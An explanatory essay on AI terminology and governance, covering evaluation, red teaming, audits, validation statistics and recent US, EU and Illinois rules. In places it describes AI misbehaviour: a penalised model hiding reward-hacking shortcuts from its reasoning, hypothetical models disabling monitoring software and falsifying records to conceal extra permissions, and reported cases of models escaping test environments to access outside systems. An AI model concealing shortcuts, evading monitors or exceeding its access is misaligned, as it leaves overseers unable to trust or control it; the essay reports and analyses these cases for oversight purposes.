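In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missiles, with a human operator making the final decision on each strike. As Hamilton told it, the operator sometimes said no, but the system "got its points by killing that threat", so it killed the operator. After the trainers began deducting points for this, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to send orders.

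The society published his remarks in its summary of the conference, under a heading about whether Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, was already here. Vice then reported that an AI-controlled drone had gone rogue and killed its operator in a simulated test, and news organisations around the world repeated the story. An Air Force spokeswoman denied that the service had run such a simulation. On 2 June the society added a correction, in which Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, "nor would we need to" in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

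The drone thought experiment is plausible in the same way as the robot that makes litter. Suppose each destroyed missile site earns 10 points, there are 10 sites, and the operator forbids 3 of the strikes. An obedient drone earns 70 points. A drone that first kills the operator earns 100, provided the scoring program gives points for strikes that nobody approved. If only approved strikes counted, the second drone would earn nothing. The simulation would also have to include an operator and a tower that the drone could hit, and the drone would have to attack them at least once before training could reinforce the attack. The thought experiment is a fair warning about careless scoring, but it doesn't show how likely a competent team is to make these mistakes.

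The correction dealt only with whether the simulation had taken place, not with the impression that such a drone would crave points and see its operator as an obstacle. A policymaker who believed this might look for a way to give drones better motives, when the more immediate remedy in the story is to stop awarding points for forbidden strikes.

### Google's 61%

A real case from October 2026 involved a penalty, which in reinforcement learning is a negative reward. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google used a penalty for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied it to the model's written reasoning. Developers read such reasoning for signs of cheating, often with the help of monitoring software.

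Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the detailed figures. Over the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the litter robot keeps a log, and the manufacturer deducts a point whenever an entry in the log records that the robot took litter out of the bin. The robot can avoid the penalty either by leaving the litter in the bin or by leaving the removal out of the log, so the penalty can reinforce either behavior.

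An official who heard only that the penalty had cut openly discussed shortcuts by 61% would probably think it had worked, and might recommend it to other developers. A rough calculation with all the figures suggests that silent shortcuts increased. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, of which about 11 were silent. If the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, the model took 126 by the end, and 36.4% of these, or about 46, were silent. A monitor that relied on the model's own account would have missed four times as many shortcuts as before, while the number it could catch fell only from 89 to 80. The 61% figure is based on vocabulary, so the model may also have been discussing some shortcuts more briefly or in other words.

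The last figure is the share of the model's shortcuts that were silent, so it would be a different mistake to report that the model cheats 36.4% of the time. If the model took shortcuts in 5% of its tasks, silent ones would affect about 1.8% of its tasks.

Google's evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the scoring ignored the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the first run. Other models might respond more or less strongly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), which drew attention to the figures, reports that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Google published the unfavourable numbers with the favourable one, and Dragan and Popa use the case to explain why the company does not penalise what models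 write in their reasoning, so quoting the 61% alone would leave out Google's main point.

### "Agent" and "hallucination"

People sometimes benefit from the misleading meaning of a word they use. LaCroix and colleagues distinguish innocent polysemy, the ordinary flexibility of words, from strategic polysemy, which exploits that flexibility for rhetorical, financial or ideological gain. Strategic polysemy can be harmless, as in a pun. They object to one form, which they call *glosslighting*, a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". In glosslighting, a company or researcher gives a familiar word a narrow technical meaning, benefits from the impression the familiar meaning makes, and retreats to the technical one when challenged.

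LaCroix and colleagues use *agent* as one of their examples. In ordinary life, an agent has intentions and may be morally responsible for what it does. A typical "agentic" product is a language model in a loop that generates text, uses software tools, stores the results and repeats until a stopping condition is met. They quote Google's description of agents as software that can "pursue goals and complete tasks on behalf of users", with "reasoning, planning, and memory". A customer may expect something like a capable assistant, but if the product books the wrong flight, the company can point out that it is only a program.

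"Agent" also has a legal meaning, which makes the word more hazardous. In law, an agent acts on behalf of a principal, who is generally bound by what the agent does within its authority. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on wrong advice about refunds from the airline's chatbot. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The British Columbia tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, called the argument "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay. The case supports the worry that talk of agents can shift responsibility away from companies, though the argument failed here.

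*Hallucination* originally meant perceiving something that isn't there. LaCroix and colleagues argue that a language model that invents a citation has produced a likely sequence of words rather than misperceived anything. They mention a headline in which Anthropic's chief executive claims that AI models "hallucinate less than humans". The comparison makes sense only if "hallucinate" means "state falsehoods", since people rarely hallucinate in the clinical sense.

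Researchers also define hallucination differently among themselves. Those who study automatic summaries often count a statement as a hallucination if the source text doesn't support it, while others count any false statement. Suppose a hospital buys software to summarise patients' notes, and the contract allows hallucinations in no more than 1% of summaries. If the notes wrongly record an allergy to penicillin and the summary repeats the error, that is a hallucination only under the second definition. If the software adds a correct warning about ibuprofen that appears nowhere in the notes, it counts only under the first. The hospital and the supplier could therefore calculate different rates from the same summaries.

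### Whether the accusation is fair

LaCroix and colleagues acknowledge that "agent" and "hallucination" both have legitimate technical histories. The people who introduced these terms were almost certainly not trying to promote a company's chatbot. "Agent" has long been the standard term in reinforcement learning, robotics and decision theory for a system that selects actions in response to its surroundings. "Hallucination" appeared in a 1982 Cambridge report on automatic summaries, where it described cases in which the system completely misread a text but gave no sign of it. In 1985 a researcher used it for a helpful intermediate step in processing fingerprint images, and later work applied it to computer-generated detail in pictures of faces.

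LaCroix and colleagues reply that a word can start innocently and become misleading when it reaches the public. Their standard is whether the misunderstanding was foreseeable, not whether anyone meant to deceive. They therefore think that researchers who keep using such words, knowing how the public will interpret them, show a "wilful disregard" for the consequences, even if they add footnotes or scare quotes. This argument has some merit, because far more people see a paper's title than its caveats. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a well-known paper on getting models to write out intermediate steps, leaves open whether the models are actually reasoning, even though its title says that they are.

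The standard is very broad, though. People outside the field could foreseeably misunderstand "reward", "learning", "memory" and "bias", so applying it strictly would mean rejecting most of the field's vocabulary. The account is also inconsistent about intent. It first describes strategic polysemy as occurring when a speaker intends to convey different meanings, but later explains "strategic" as referring to foreseeable effects and institutional incentives. The term "glosslighting" itself comes close to meeting the paper's definition of glosslighting, because most readers will associate it with deliberate manipulation, and only a footnote explains that gaslighting need not be deliberate.

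There is also little evidence about what readers believe. The paper cites headlines, but doesn't test whether people expect different things of a chatbot when they hear "hallucination" rather than "made-up answer". The misunderstanding may be fading. Cambridge Dictionary chose "hallucinate" as its word of the year for 2023 because of its new AI sense, and anyone who has learned that sense is less likely to think of the clinical one. "Hallucination" is also an odd choice for hype, since it draws attention to a defect.

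The paper's suggested replacements are a mixed success. It defines an "agent" as a model in "a control loop with memory, tools, and a task-selection policy", which is clear enough for a procurement officer, apart from the word "policy". It replaces "hallucination" with "output divergence from training distribution". That seems wrong, because a model can repeat a falsehood that is common in its training data, and an original poem may diverge from the data without being false. It also fits badly with the paper's explanation that an invented citation is *likely* given the training data. "False or unsupported statement" would be easier to understand and closer to what people usually mean.

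The accusation is strongest against a company that advertises an agent's judgement to customers but denies in court that the product has judgement. It is much weaker against a researcher who uses a standard term in a specialist paper, even if a journalist later misreads it.

### Psychological words in rules for AI

In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) make a related complaint about the people who govern AI. They argue that words such as *learning*, *memory*, *values* and *trust* come with assumptions about humans, and that organisations design the wrong safeguards when they apply these words to AI agents. They list 23 borrowed terms and 14 replacements, and propose six questions for checking a contract, policy or law.

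*Learning* is their best example. They accept that a model learns in training, because its weights change. After release, the weights usually stay fixed while people use the model. If a pharmacist corrects a hospital's dosing assistant on Monday, it may well repeat the error on Tuesday unless someone has retrained it or the software has saved the correction and supplies it again. A human trainee would probably remember. If the hospital's rules say that the assistant "learns from its mistakes", staff might check its recommendations less carefully after a few corrections, without good reason.

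The paper opens with Microsoft's Bing Chat, which declared its love for a journalist and threatened users within days of its launch in February 2023. Microsoft said long conversations could leave the model "confused". It limited the length of conversations, made the system disconnect when users mentioned feelings, and offered a choice of tones. Lasser-Chere and colleagues see these measures as ways of treating a confused person. They think describing the behavior as shifting statistical outputs would have drawn attention to other remedies, such as separate filters and software that detects unusual changes during a conversation.

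They also concede that they "cannot show that different vocabulary would have produced different engineering decisions". This is a large concession, because the paper's subtitle says that psychological vocabulary *produces* governance failures. The example gives their claim little support, since they admit that limiting conversation length is also a sensible way to manage a statistical system. Microsoft's engineers presumably knew they were dealing with a neural network, whatever word the company used in its blog post. The narrower claim that vocabulary affects which solutions people think of is plausible, but the paper includes no experiments or interviews to support it.

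Its analysis of the EU AI Act has similar problems. Article 5 prohibits certain AI systems that deploy "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" (here "deploy" means "use", not "release a model"). Lasser-Chere and colleagues argue that "purposefully" makes the ban depend on the AI's intentions. The word is awkward, but the article prohibits people and companies from selling or using such systems, and it applies if the techniques have the objective *or the effect* of distorting behaviour. A regulator could often concentrate on the effect. Lasser-Chere and colleagues also object to "lifecycle" because it suggests a biography, but engineers use the word for machines such as pumps.

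Changing the words would also cause problems. Lasser-Chere and colleagues recognise that companies can't drop terms such as "automated decision-making", which have a specific meaning in law. They suggest using the new vocabulary for internal work and keeping a list that maps it to the legal terms, so compliance staff would have to learn two sets of terms. Some of the new terms are hardly neutral. For example, they would call an agent's explanation of its own behaviour a "post-hoc mirage", which replaces a psychological metaphor with an optical one. They also recommend technical controls to accompany the new vocabulary, and cite their own related work on a product from Redpanda, the company that employs two of them. This connection gives readers a reason to examine the recommendation carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

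The advice behind "post-hoc mirage" is still useful. Lasser-Chere and colleagues want auditors to rely on independent records of what a system did, because the process that produced an error also produces the explanation of it. Google's figures support this. By the end of the run, the model's reasoning omitted more than a third of the shortcuts it took. But "mirage" is too dismissive, because at the start of the same run the reasoning included almost nine in ten of the shortcuts, and an auditor who ignored it would have missed good evidence.

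## Evaluation, red teaming and audit

Policy texts often use "evaluation" both when a researcher measures what a system can do and when an auditor compares its records with the rules it should follow. In machine learning, the word means a test that measures what a model can do or tends to do, while officials ordinarily use it for almost any considered judgement, including one written by someone who has never used the model.

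### Six procedures

If a supplier tells the hospital that it has "evaluated" its dosing system, it could mean any of these procedures.

| Procedure | Who usually performs it | Criterion | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Developers, academics, testing firms | Correct answers to a fixed set of tasks | The model did well on these tasks, in this set-up |
| Test of maximum capability | Developers, government institutes, specialist firms | A level of dangerous ability, often one the developer chose | Testers who tried hard could not get the model to reach that level |
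| Test of tendency | Developers, government institutes, specialist firms | A list of things the model should not do unasked | The model behaved well in these scenarios |
| Red teaming | People playing the attacker, from inside or outside the company | The attacker's goal, such as obtaining a forbidden answer | This team did not succeed with the time and access it had |
| Audit | Someone independent, in the strict sense of the word | A law, a standard or the company's own published rules | The company followed those rules, as far as the evidence shows |
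| Conformity assessment | The provider, or an outside body approved for the purpose | The legal requirements for the product | The product meets the requirements for sale |

Passing an evaluation can mean scoring high or low, depending on what it tests. A hospital wants a high score on a dosing benchmark, but a low score is more reassuring on a test of whether a model can help design a virus. A model can also score low because the testers used it poorly. People who test for maximum capability therefore give the model good tools, let it try several times and often use a version without the normal refusals. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should match the effort that someone misusing the model could realistically make.

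A test of tendency, such as the earlier check for self-copying, needs the opposite approach because it measures what the model does without encouragement. The result is less reliable if the model can detect the test.

Benchmarks are the cheapest of the six to repeat, but their names don't always make clear what they measure. Chatbot Arena asks people to compare answers from two models. Another benchmark, Arena-Hard, uses questions filtered from Chatbot Arena. When Vishwarupe and colleagues checked both for eight aspects of how models interact with users, they found that Chatbot Arena measured four at least partly and Arena-Hard only one. A buyer therefore can't treat the two as interchangeable just because they share questions.

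Red teaming began as a military exercise in which some officers played the enemy. In computer security, a red team attacks an organisation as a real intruder would. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked, used the term more loosely for structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. Under that definition, red teaming could be an afternoon of volunteers typing provocative prompts or two months of work by specialists with access to the model's weights. If a company says it "red-teamed" its model, readers still need to know who did the testing, how long it lasted and what they found.

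The meaning of "audit" has drifted in a similar way. An accountant who audits a company checks its books against accounting rules and signs an opinion. AI researchers use the word for many kinds of outside study. Vishwarupe and colleagues call their review of benchmarks an audit, although the benchmarks' makers had no rules to comply with. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires a "bias audit", in which an independent auditor calculates how often a tool favours people of each sex and race. The law doesn't set a maximum difference, so an employer can publish results that show a large one and still comply with the audit requirement.

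"Conformity assessment" is a more settled term, but it can wrongly suggest that an outside inspector always does the assessing. Fine explains in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* that the EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. The Act lets providers of many high-risk systems, including credit-scoring software, assess their own systems. The dosing system would probably need an outside body because it is also a medical device.

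### Two meanings of validation

Suppose the supplier has 10,000 past cases. It trains the model on 7,000, uses 1,500 to tune it and choose among 20 versions, and keeps the last 1,500 for a final test. Machine learning engineers call the second group the validation set. The chosen version's score on that set tends to be too high because the supplier used the same cases to choose it. If all 20 versions were really right 95% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the best would score about 96% by chance. The supplier therefore needs to test the chosen version on the last 1,500 cases, which played no part in the choice.

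In engineering, validation means proof that a finished product is fit for its intended use. For the dosing system, this could include watching nurses use it with real pumps, on the kind of ward and for the kind of patients the manufacturer intends. Medical-device rules use the word in this sense and require objective evidence.

A supplier could truthfully tell a hospital that it had "validated" a model, meaning that it had picked the best of 20 versions. The hospital's equipment manager could take this to mean that someone had proved the system fit for the ward. This misunderstanding is serious because the engineers' validation data helped shape the model, so it is poor evidence that the system is fit for the ward.

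The EU AI Act uses "validation" in both senses. It defines "validation data" as data for evaluating a trained system and tuning it, among other things to stop it from fitting its training examples too closely. Elsewhere it uses the engineering sense, requiring providers of high-risk systems to have "examination, test and validation procedures". The first sense always comes with the word "data", so a careful reader can tell them apart. The US Food and Drug Administration addressed the risk of confusion in draft guidance on AI in medical devices in January 2025, noting that AI developers often use "validation" for tuning and explaining that it would use the word in the medical-device sense.

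### What a clean result supports

Suppose the hospital tests the system on 300 prescriptions, chosen independently and at random, and finds no dangerous errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is therefore just under 1%, so the test result is compatible with anywhere from no failures to about 10,000 in a million uses. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs quickly gives nearly the same bound.

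The system may fail far fewer than 10,000 times, or never, but the test can't rule out a failure rate close to 1%, and it is very bad at detecting rates far below that. The hospital's model, which gives one dangerous dose in 10,000 prescriptions, would get through 300 runs without an error 97% of the time. To bring the upper bound down to one in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 clean runs, and for one in a million, about 3 million.

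The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If the testers wrote 30 prescriptions and reworded each of them ten times, the model might respond the same way to all ten versions. In the worst case, the testers would have only 30 separate pieces of evidence, and the upper bound would rise to 9.5%. The 300 cases must also resemble actual use. If they all involved adults, the testers could conclude nothing about children from the result, however many runs they did.

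Repeated attempts also make a pass less meaningful. A system with an error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-run test. If the supplier changes the software slightly after each failure without improving it, and uses 300 new cases each time, the chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts is about 63%. A supplier who then reports only the successful test has used it as a validation set in the machine learning sense, and the hospital would be wrong to treat it as validation in the engineering sense.

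The bound also doesn't apply to an attacker who seeks out the failures. Counting clean runs can't be the main evidence about catastrophes, because a regulator worried about an event that might happen once in a hundred million uses will never see enough runs. A test of maximum capability can provide better evidence, because if skilled people with good tools can't get the model to design a weapon, it matters less how often ordinary users ask.

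### One model, two scores

A score depends on both the model and the software around it. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests. The model scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public before the launch and reports that humans can solve every game. The test measures whether a player finishes and how many actions they need.

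ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two set-ups used to test an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the visible notes it chooses to keep. In the adapted one, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in the adapted one.

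The amount of reasoning testers allow also affects scores, but mainly in the standard set-up. There, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With no reasoning, it scored 35.2%, about twice its low-effort score. In the adapted set-up, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. Someone could therefore accurately report the same model's score on the same test as either 17.5% or 99.9%.

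Comparisons between versions can be very misleading if they mix set-ups. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the best standard score rose by 7.6 percentage points and the best adapted score by 0.1. A journalist who compared the old standard score with the new adapted one would report a 37.3-point jump. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), a Brazilian news story, puts the 100% in its headline without mentioning the set-up.

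ARC Prize now publishes both results and treats them as measuring different things. The standard set-up compares models from different companies under identical conditions, while the adapted one shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. The higher score is the relevant one for a test of maximum capability. If a company's framework required extra safeguards once a model scored 90% on some dangerous task, a gap this large could determine whether the company applied them.

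Neither score is much evidence of whether the model would be pleasant or safe to use. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very intelligent and very good at doing what an AI grader will mark highly, but poor at working out what a user wants. This is his own judgement, based partly on other users' reactions, and ARC Prize never meant its games to measure these qualities.

### "Model evaluation" and "assessments" in law

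Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art, including by carrying out and documenting adversarial testing. The Act doesn't define "model evaluation", but the code of practice gives examples, including sets of questions, benchmarks, red teaming and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

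Article 55 explicitly requires adversarial testing, so a developer that ran only benchmarks would not meet it. Developers otherwise have considerable freedom in how they test, at least until technical standards for such tests are agreed. The duty covers the model, not the products that other companies build on it. If the dosing system's supplier built it on a general-purpose model, the evaluation by the model's developer might cover cyberattacks and biological weapons in great detail without including any prescriptions. That evaluation couldn't replace the dosing system's conformity assessment.

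California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a vaguer word, "assessments", for the work on catastrophic risk that large developers must summarise in their transparency reports. Gluck observes that neither law explicitly requires any particular test, which leaves it unclear how much testing is enough. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had made a similar point about an earlier draft of SB 53, which required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess such risks but set no standards for their plans.

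Two developers can both report an assessment of biological risk, provided each follows its own framework, even if their methods differ greatly. One might recruit volunteers and compare how well they plan a laboratory procedure with and without its model, while the other might ask three employees to discuss the risk for an afternoon. Readers may see the difference in the published summary, but only if it describes the method.

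This flexibility makes sense because a statute that named ARC-AGI-3 as its official test would already need amending, since the leading model now gets everything right in one of the two set-ups. But the legislature could have required developers to state what kind of test they ran, how many times and in what set-up, without naming a benchmark.

### Deception inside a test

SB 53's rules on incidents distinguish tests from real use more carefully. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state, including when a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quotes an exception for deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The law as enacted also requires that the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, a condition quoted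 in the online explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.

The exception is narrower than "anything that happens in a test". Imagine three events at a developer:

- A red team tells the model that its replacement is ready and leaves the monitoring software where the model can reach it. The model disables the software and lies about it. The team designed the test to provoke this, so the exception applies.
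- Engineers run an ordinary coding benchmark. The model changes the monitoring records to conceal that it has given itself wider permissions. This happened in an evaluation, but not in one designed to elicit deception, so the exception doesn't apply.
- The model does the same thing while employees are using it for their normal work. There was no evaluation, and the exception is irrelevant.

The developer would have to report the second and third events if they demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, and it would initially judge for itself whether they did. A small lie about an unfinished task would almost certainly not count.

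Without the exception, a developer that looked hard for deception would have to file more reports than one that didn't look. Suppose it ran 1,000 trials and the model deceived the testers in 40 of them. The state would learn less from 40 incident reports than from a single summary of the experiment, and having to file them might discourage the developer from running it again. The drawback of the exception is that officials may hear later about a warning sign that first appears in the laboratory, though they won't necessarily miss it, because developers must still summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

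The reporting deadlines differ between states. If a developer discovered such an incident on 1 March 2027, California would require a report within 15 days. New York, whose definition Gluck describes as identical, would require one within 72 hours of the developer having grounds to reasonably believe that the incident had occurred. Illinois will also allow 72 hours for critical safety incidents, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Gluck's chart of the two older laws is a useful guide to deadlines, but its summary of the deception clause leaves out the exception for evaluations. A compliance officer who worked from the chart could report evaluation results that neither law requires developers to report.

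The EU's corresponding term is "serious incident". As Fine points out, it covers a wider range of harm, including damage to the environment and violations of fundamental rights. But it applies only when harm has resulted, so a model that tricked its developer without causing harm might be a reportable incident in California but not in the EU.

### Tests reported as events

Newspapers don't have to observe this distinction. In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained two programs to bargain with each other over hats, balls and books. The training rewarded good deals but not good English, and when the researchers adjusted both programs at once, the programs drifted into sentences such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". The researchers wanted programs that could bargain with people, so they changed the training to keep the language recognisable.

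Some weeks later, news sites reported that Facebook's engineers had panicked and shut down an AI that had invented its own language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage irresponsible and explained that changing the parameters of an experiment was not the same as "shutting down AI". The fact-checking site Snopes rated the story false. Unlike Colonel Hamilton's drone simulation, the experiment had really taken place, and its odd sentences were genuine. But the news sites invented an emergency by presenting a routine adjustment to a laboratory test as a narrowly prevented escape.

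An incident that begins in a test can still cause real harm. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from an evaluation and then accessed other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments. Claude's intrusions were real, but a spokesman could truthfully say that they happened "during testing", and listeners might picture a simulation.

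SB 53 doesn't clearly cover such a case either. An intrusion that caused no death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk would be a critical incident under the law only if it qualified as deception. If the model broke into an outside system without deceiving its developer, the developer could probably treat the event as not reportable. If the model did deceive the developer, whether the exception applied would depend on what the testers had designed the evaluation to elicit. The exception would presumably not cover a test of hacking skill, because such a test isn't designed to elicit deception.

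### What the new auditors must check

The intrusions influenced the accord on "Super Intelligence" that Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino links them to the accord's clause on models that hack or access systems in unintended ways. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. December reports name xAI's parent company, SpaceX, instead of xAI.

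The accord has four layers. A company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including risks from hacking, biology and chemical weapons, during training and deployment. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent "external auditor or evaluator" should also assess whether the controls work. Finally, an independent board committee should oversee the arrangements and receive reports from everyone involved.

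An auditor under this accord therefore assesses the company's controls, not directly whether its models are safe. Suppose a developer uses software to stop its models from reaching the internet during tests. The auditor might look at the records, try to get through the barrier and ask what the company did after the last failure. A good result would show that the barrier works, but not what the model would do if it reached the internet or whether the company had chosen the right barriers.

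The wording "auditor or evaluator" doesn't specify the kind of expert. An accounting firm would be used to examining controls but might not know how to attack them. A laboratory that tests models would know how, but might have no experience giving a formal opinion on a company's compliance. Both could do useful work, and the public would need to know which kind of report each had produced.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies agreed on dates in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. It should have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by the same day. In the headline, the auditors "monitor model safety", but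 Stan's list of the commitments gives that task to the internal team.

The deadline for auditors applies only to hiring them, so a company can meet its commitment by signing a contract on 31 December, with no date set for finishing the work. It may also hire the auditor a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor would check. This order could be useful, because an experienced auditor could help spot standards that are too vague to check. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later judge controls based partly on its own advice.

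Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding, while Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of it as "nonbinding". The two descriptions are compatible because Trump was talking about honour, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that missed the deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no fine under the accord itself.

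Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, while California and New York do not require independent audits. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The law sets detailed rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report. According to the legislature's summary, reproduced in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, it also regulates the auditor's access and how long the results must be kept.

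Law firms describe the scope of the audit slightly differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the auditor checks the developer's compliance with the Act's obligations and assesses its internal compliance controls. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to compliance with the Act's "framework requirements", which sounds narrower. The difference could matter if a developer followed its risk framework but reported a critical incident two weeks late. The auditor should notice the late report under Skadden's description, but it might fall outside the audit under Morrison Foerster's, unless the framework covered incident reporting.

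On either description, the Illinois audit is closer to an accountant's audit than to a researcher's. It also differs from the outside testing that developers must describe in their transparency reports. A developer could hire a laboratory to spend months attacking its model and still need the Illinois audit, because the laboratory would not have checked whether the developer followed the Act.

An audit of this kind can catch a company that promises tests and doesn't run them, or that hides a bad result. Those are serious failures that outsiders today have little chance of discovering. But the developer writes much of what the auditor checks. Suppose its framework promises 300 trials of whether a model will help someone make a nerve agent, with no successes allowed. An auditor can confirm from the records that the developer ran 300 independent trials, that none succeeded and that nobody discarded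 an earlier batch. Those results are still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 1%. Without an outside standard, the auditor has no obvious basis for saying that 300 trials were too few.

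## How standards bodies and legislators fix definitions

An auditor who thinks that 300 trials are too few needs a rule that the developer didn't write, as does a regulator who wants "evaluation" to have a specific meaning. At standards bodies, experts negotiate the wording of such rules. Legislators write definitions into law, sometimes including a number. So far, they have done more to define which companies are frontier developers than to define safety.

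### How a committee writes a definition

ISO/IEC 22989, published in July 2022 after about four years' work, is the nearest thing to an international dictionary of AI. A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote it. The committee's members are national standards bodies, which send experts from companies, universities and governments.

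Two thirds of the members who vote must approve a new project, and several of them must promise to supply experts. These experts write a working draft, often by comparing definitions in older standards. The committee circulates a draft for comment and considers the replies. National bodies then have 12 weeks to vote on a fuller draft. It passes if two thirds of the committee's voting members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If the only votes came from 30 committee members, with 22 in favor and 8 against, the draft would fail because almost 27% of the votes were negative. A further vote on the final text may follow. After publication, members decide at least every five years whether to keep, revise or withdraw the standard.

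ISO's drafting rules require a definition that can replace the term in a sentence, which is close to Chalmers's method of elimination. ISO/IEC 22989 defines safety as the expectation that a system does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. If a supplier promises a hospital a "safe" dosing system, the hospital can substitute the definition and see that the promise leaves out the conditions. The standard can't specify those conditions because it covers every kind of AI system. A small minority of countries can also block a draft, which encourages committees to choose general wording that few members dislike.

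### How a standard gains legal force

Companies can ignore a standard unless a contract or a law gives them a reason to follow it. California's SB 53 gives large developers such a reason indirectly, by requiring them to explain in their published frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards, and then to follow those frameworks.

European law gives standards a much stronger role. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards that support a particular law. A technical committee drafts them, national bodies comment and vote, and the Commission checks whether the result fits the law. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow such a harmonised standard get a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities must presume they meet the legal requirements it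 covers.

Suppose a company sells credit-scoring software, which the EU AI Act treats as high-risk. The Act requires a risk management system but describes it in general terms. If the company follows a harmonised standard on risk management, it is presumed to comply, and an official who thinks its precautions are inadequate has to show why. The company may use another method, but then it has to make its own case from the Act's general wording. Most companies will want the presumption, so the standards committee's definitions will shape what the law means in practice. The EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though private bodies write it.

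This makes it more serious when a standard and a statute define the same term differently. ISO/IEC 22989 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If the scoring software wrongly refuses 200 reliable borrowers a year, each worth €100 in profit, the lender loses €20,000, which is a small risk to its financial objectives. Under the Act, the risk depends on the harm to the 200 people. The lender could reach a similar result by including fair treatment among its objectives, but the ISO definition doesn't require that.

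CEN and CENELEC's joint AI committee, JTC 21, adopted ISO/IEC 22989 as a European standard in 2023, but it has had to write its own standards for the Act's requirements. It missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for these. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to let key drafts skip the final vote if they passed the first one. This saves months but removes a chance to notice that two national bodies have understood the same word differently. The next month, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk rules, partly because the standards were not ready.

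### What the vocabularies contain

Some other vocabularies collect existing definitions without choosing one for each term. NIST's *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (2023) covers several hundred terms and often lists more than one definition for a term. This is useful to someone trying to understand a document, but if a contract relies on the glossary to define a word, the parties may have several definitions to choose from.

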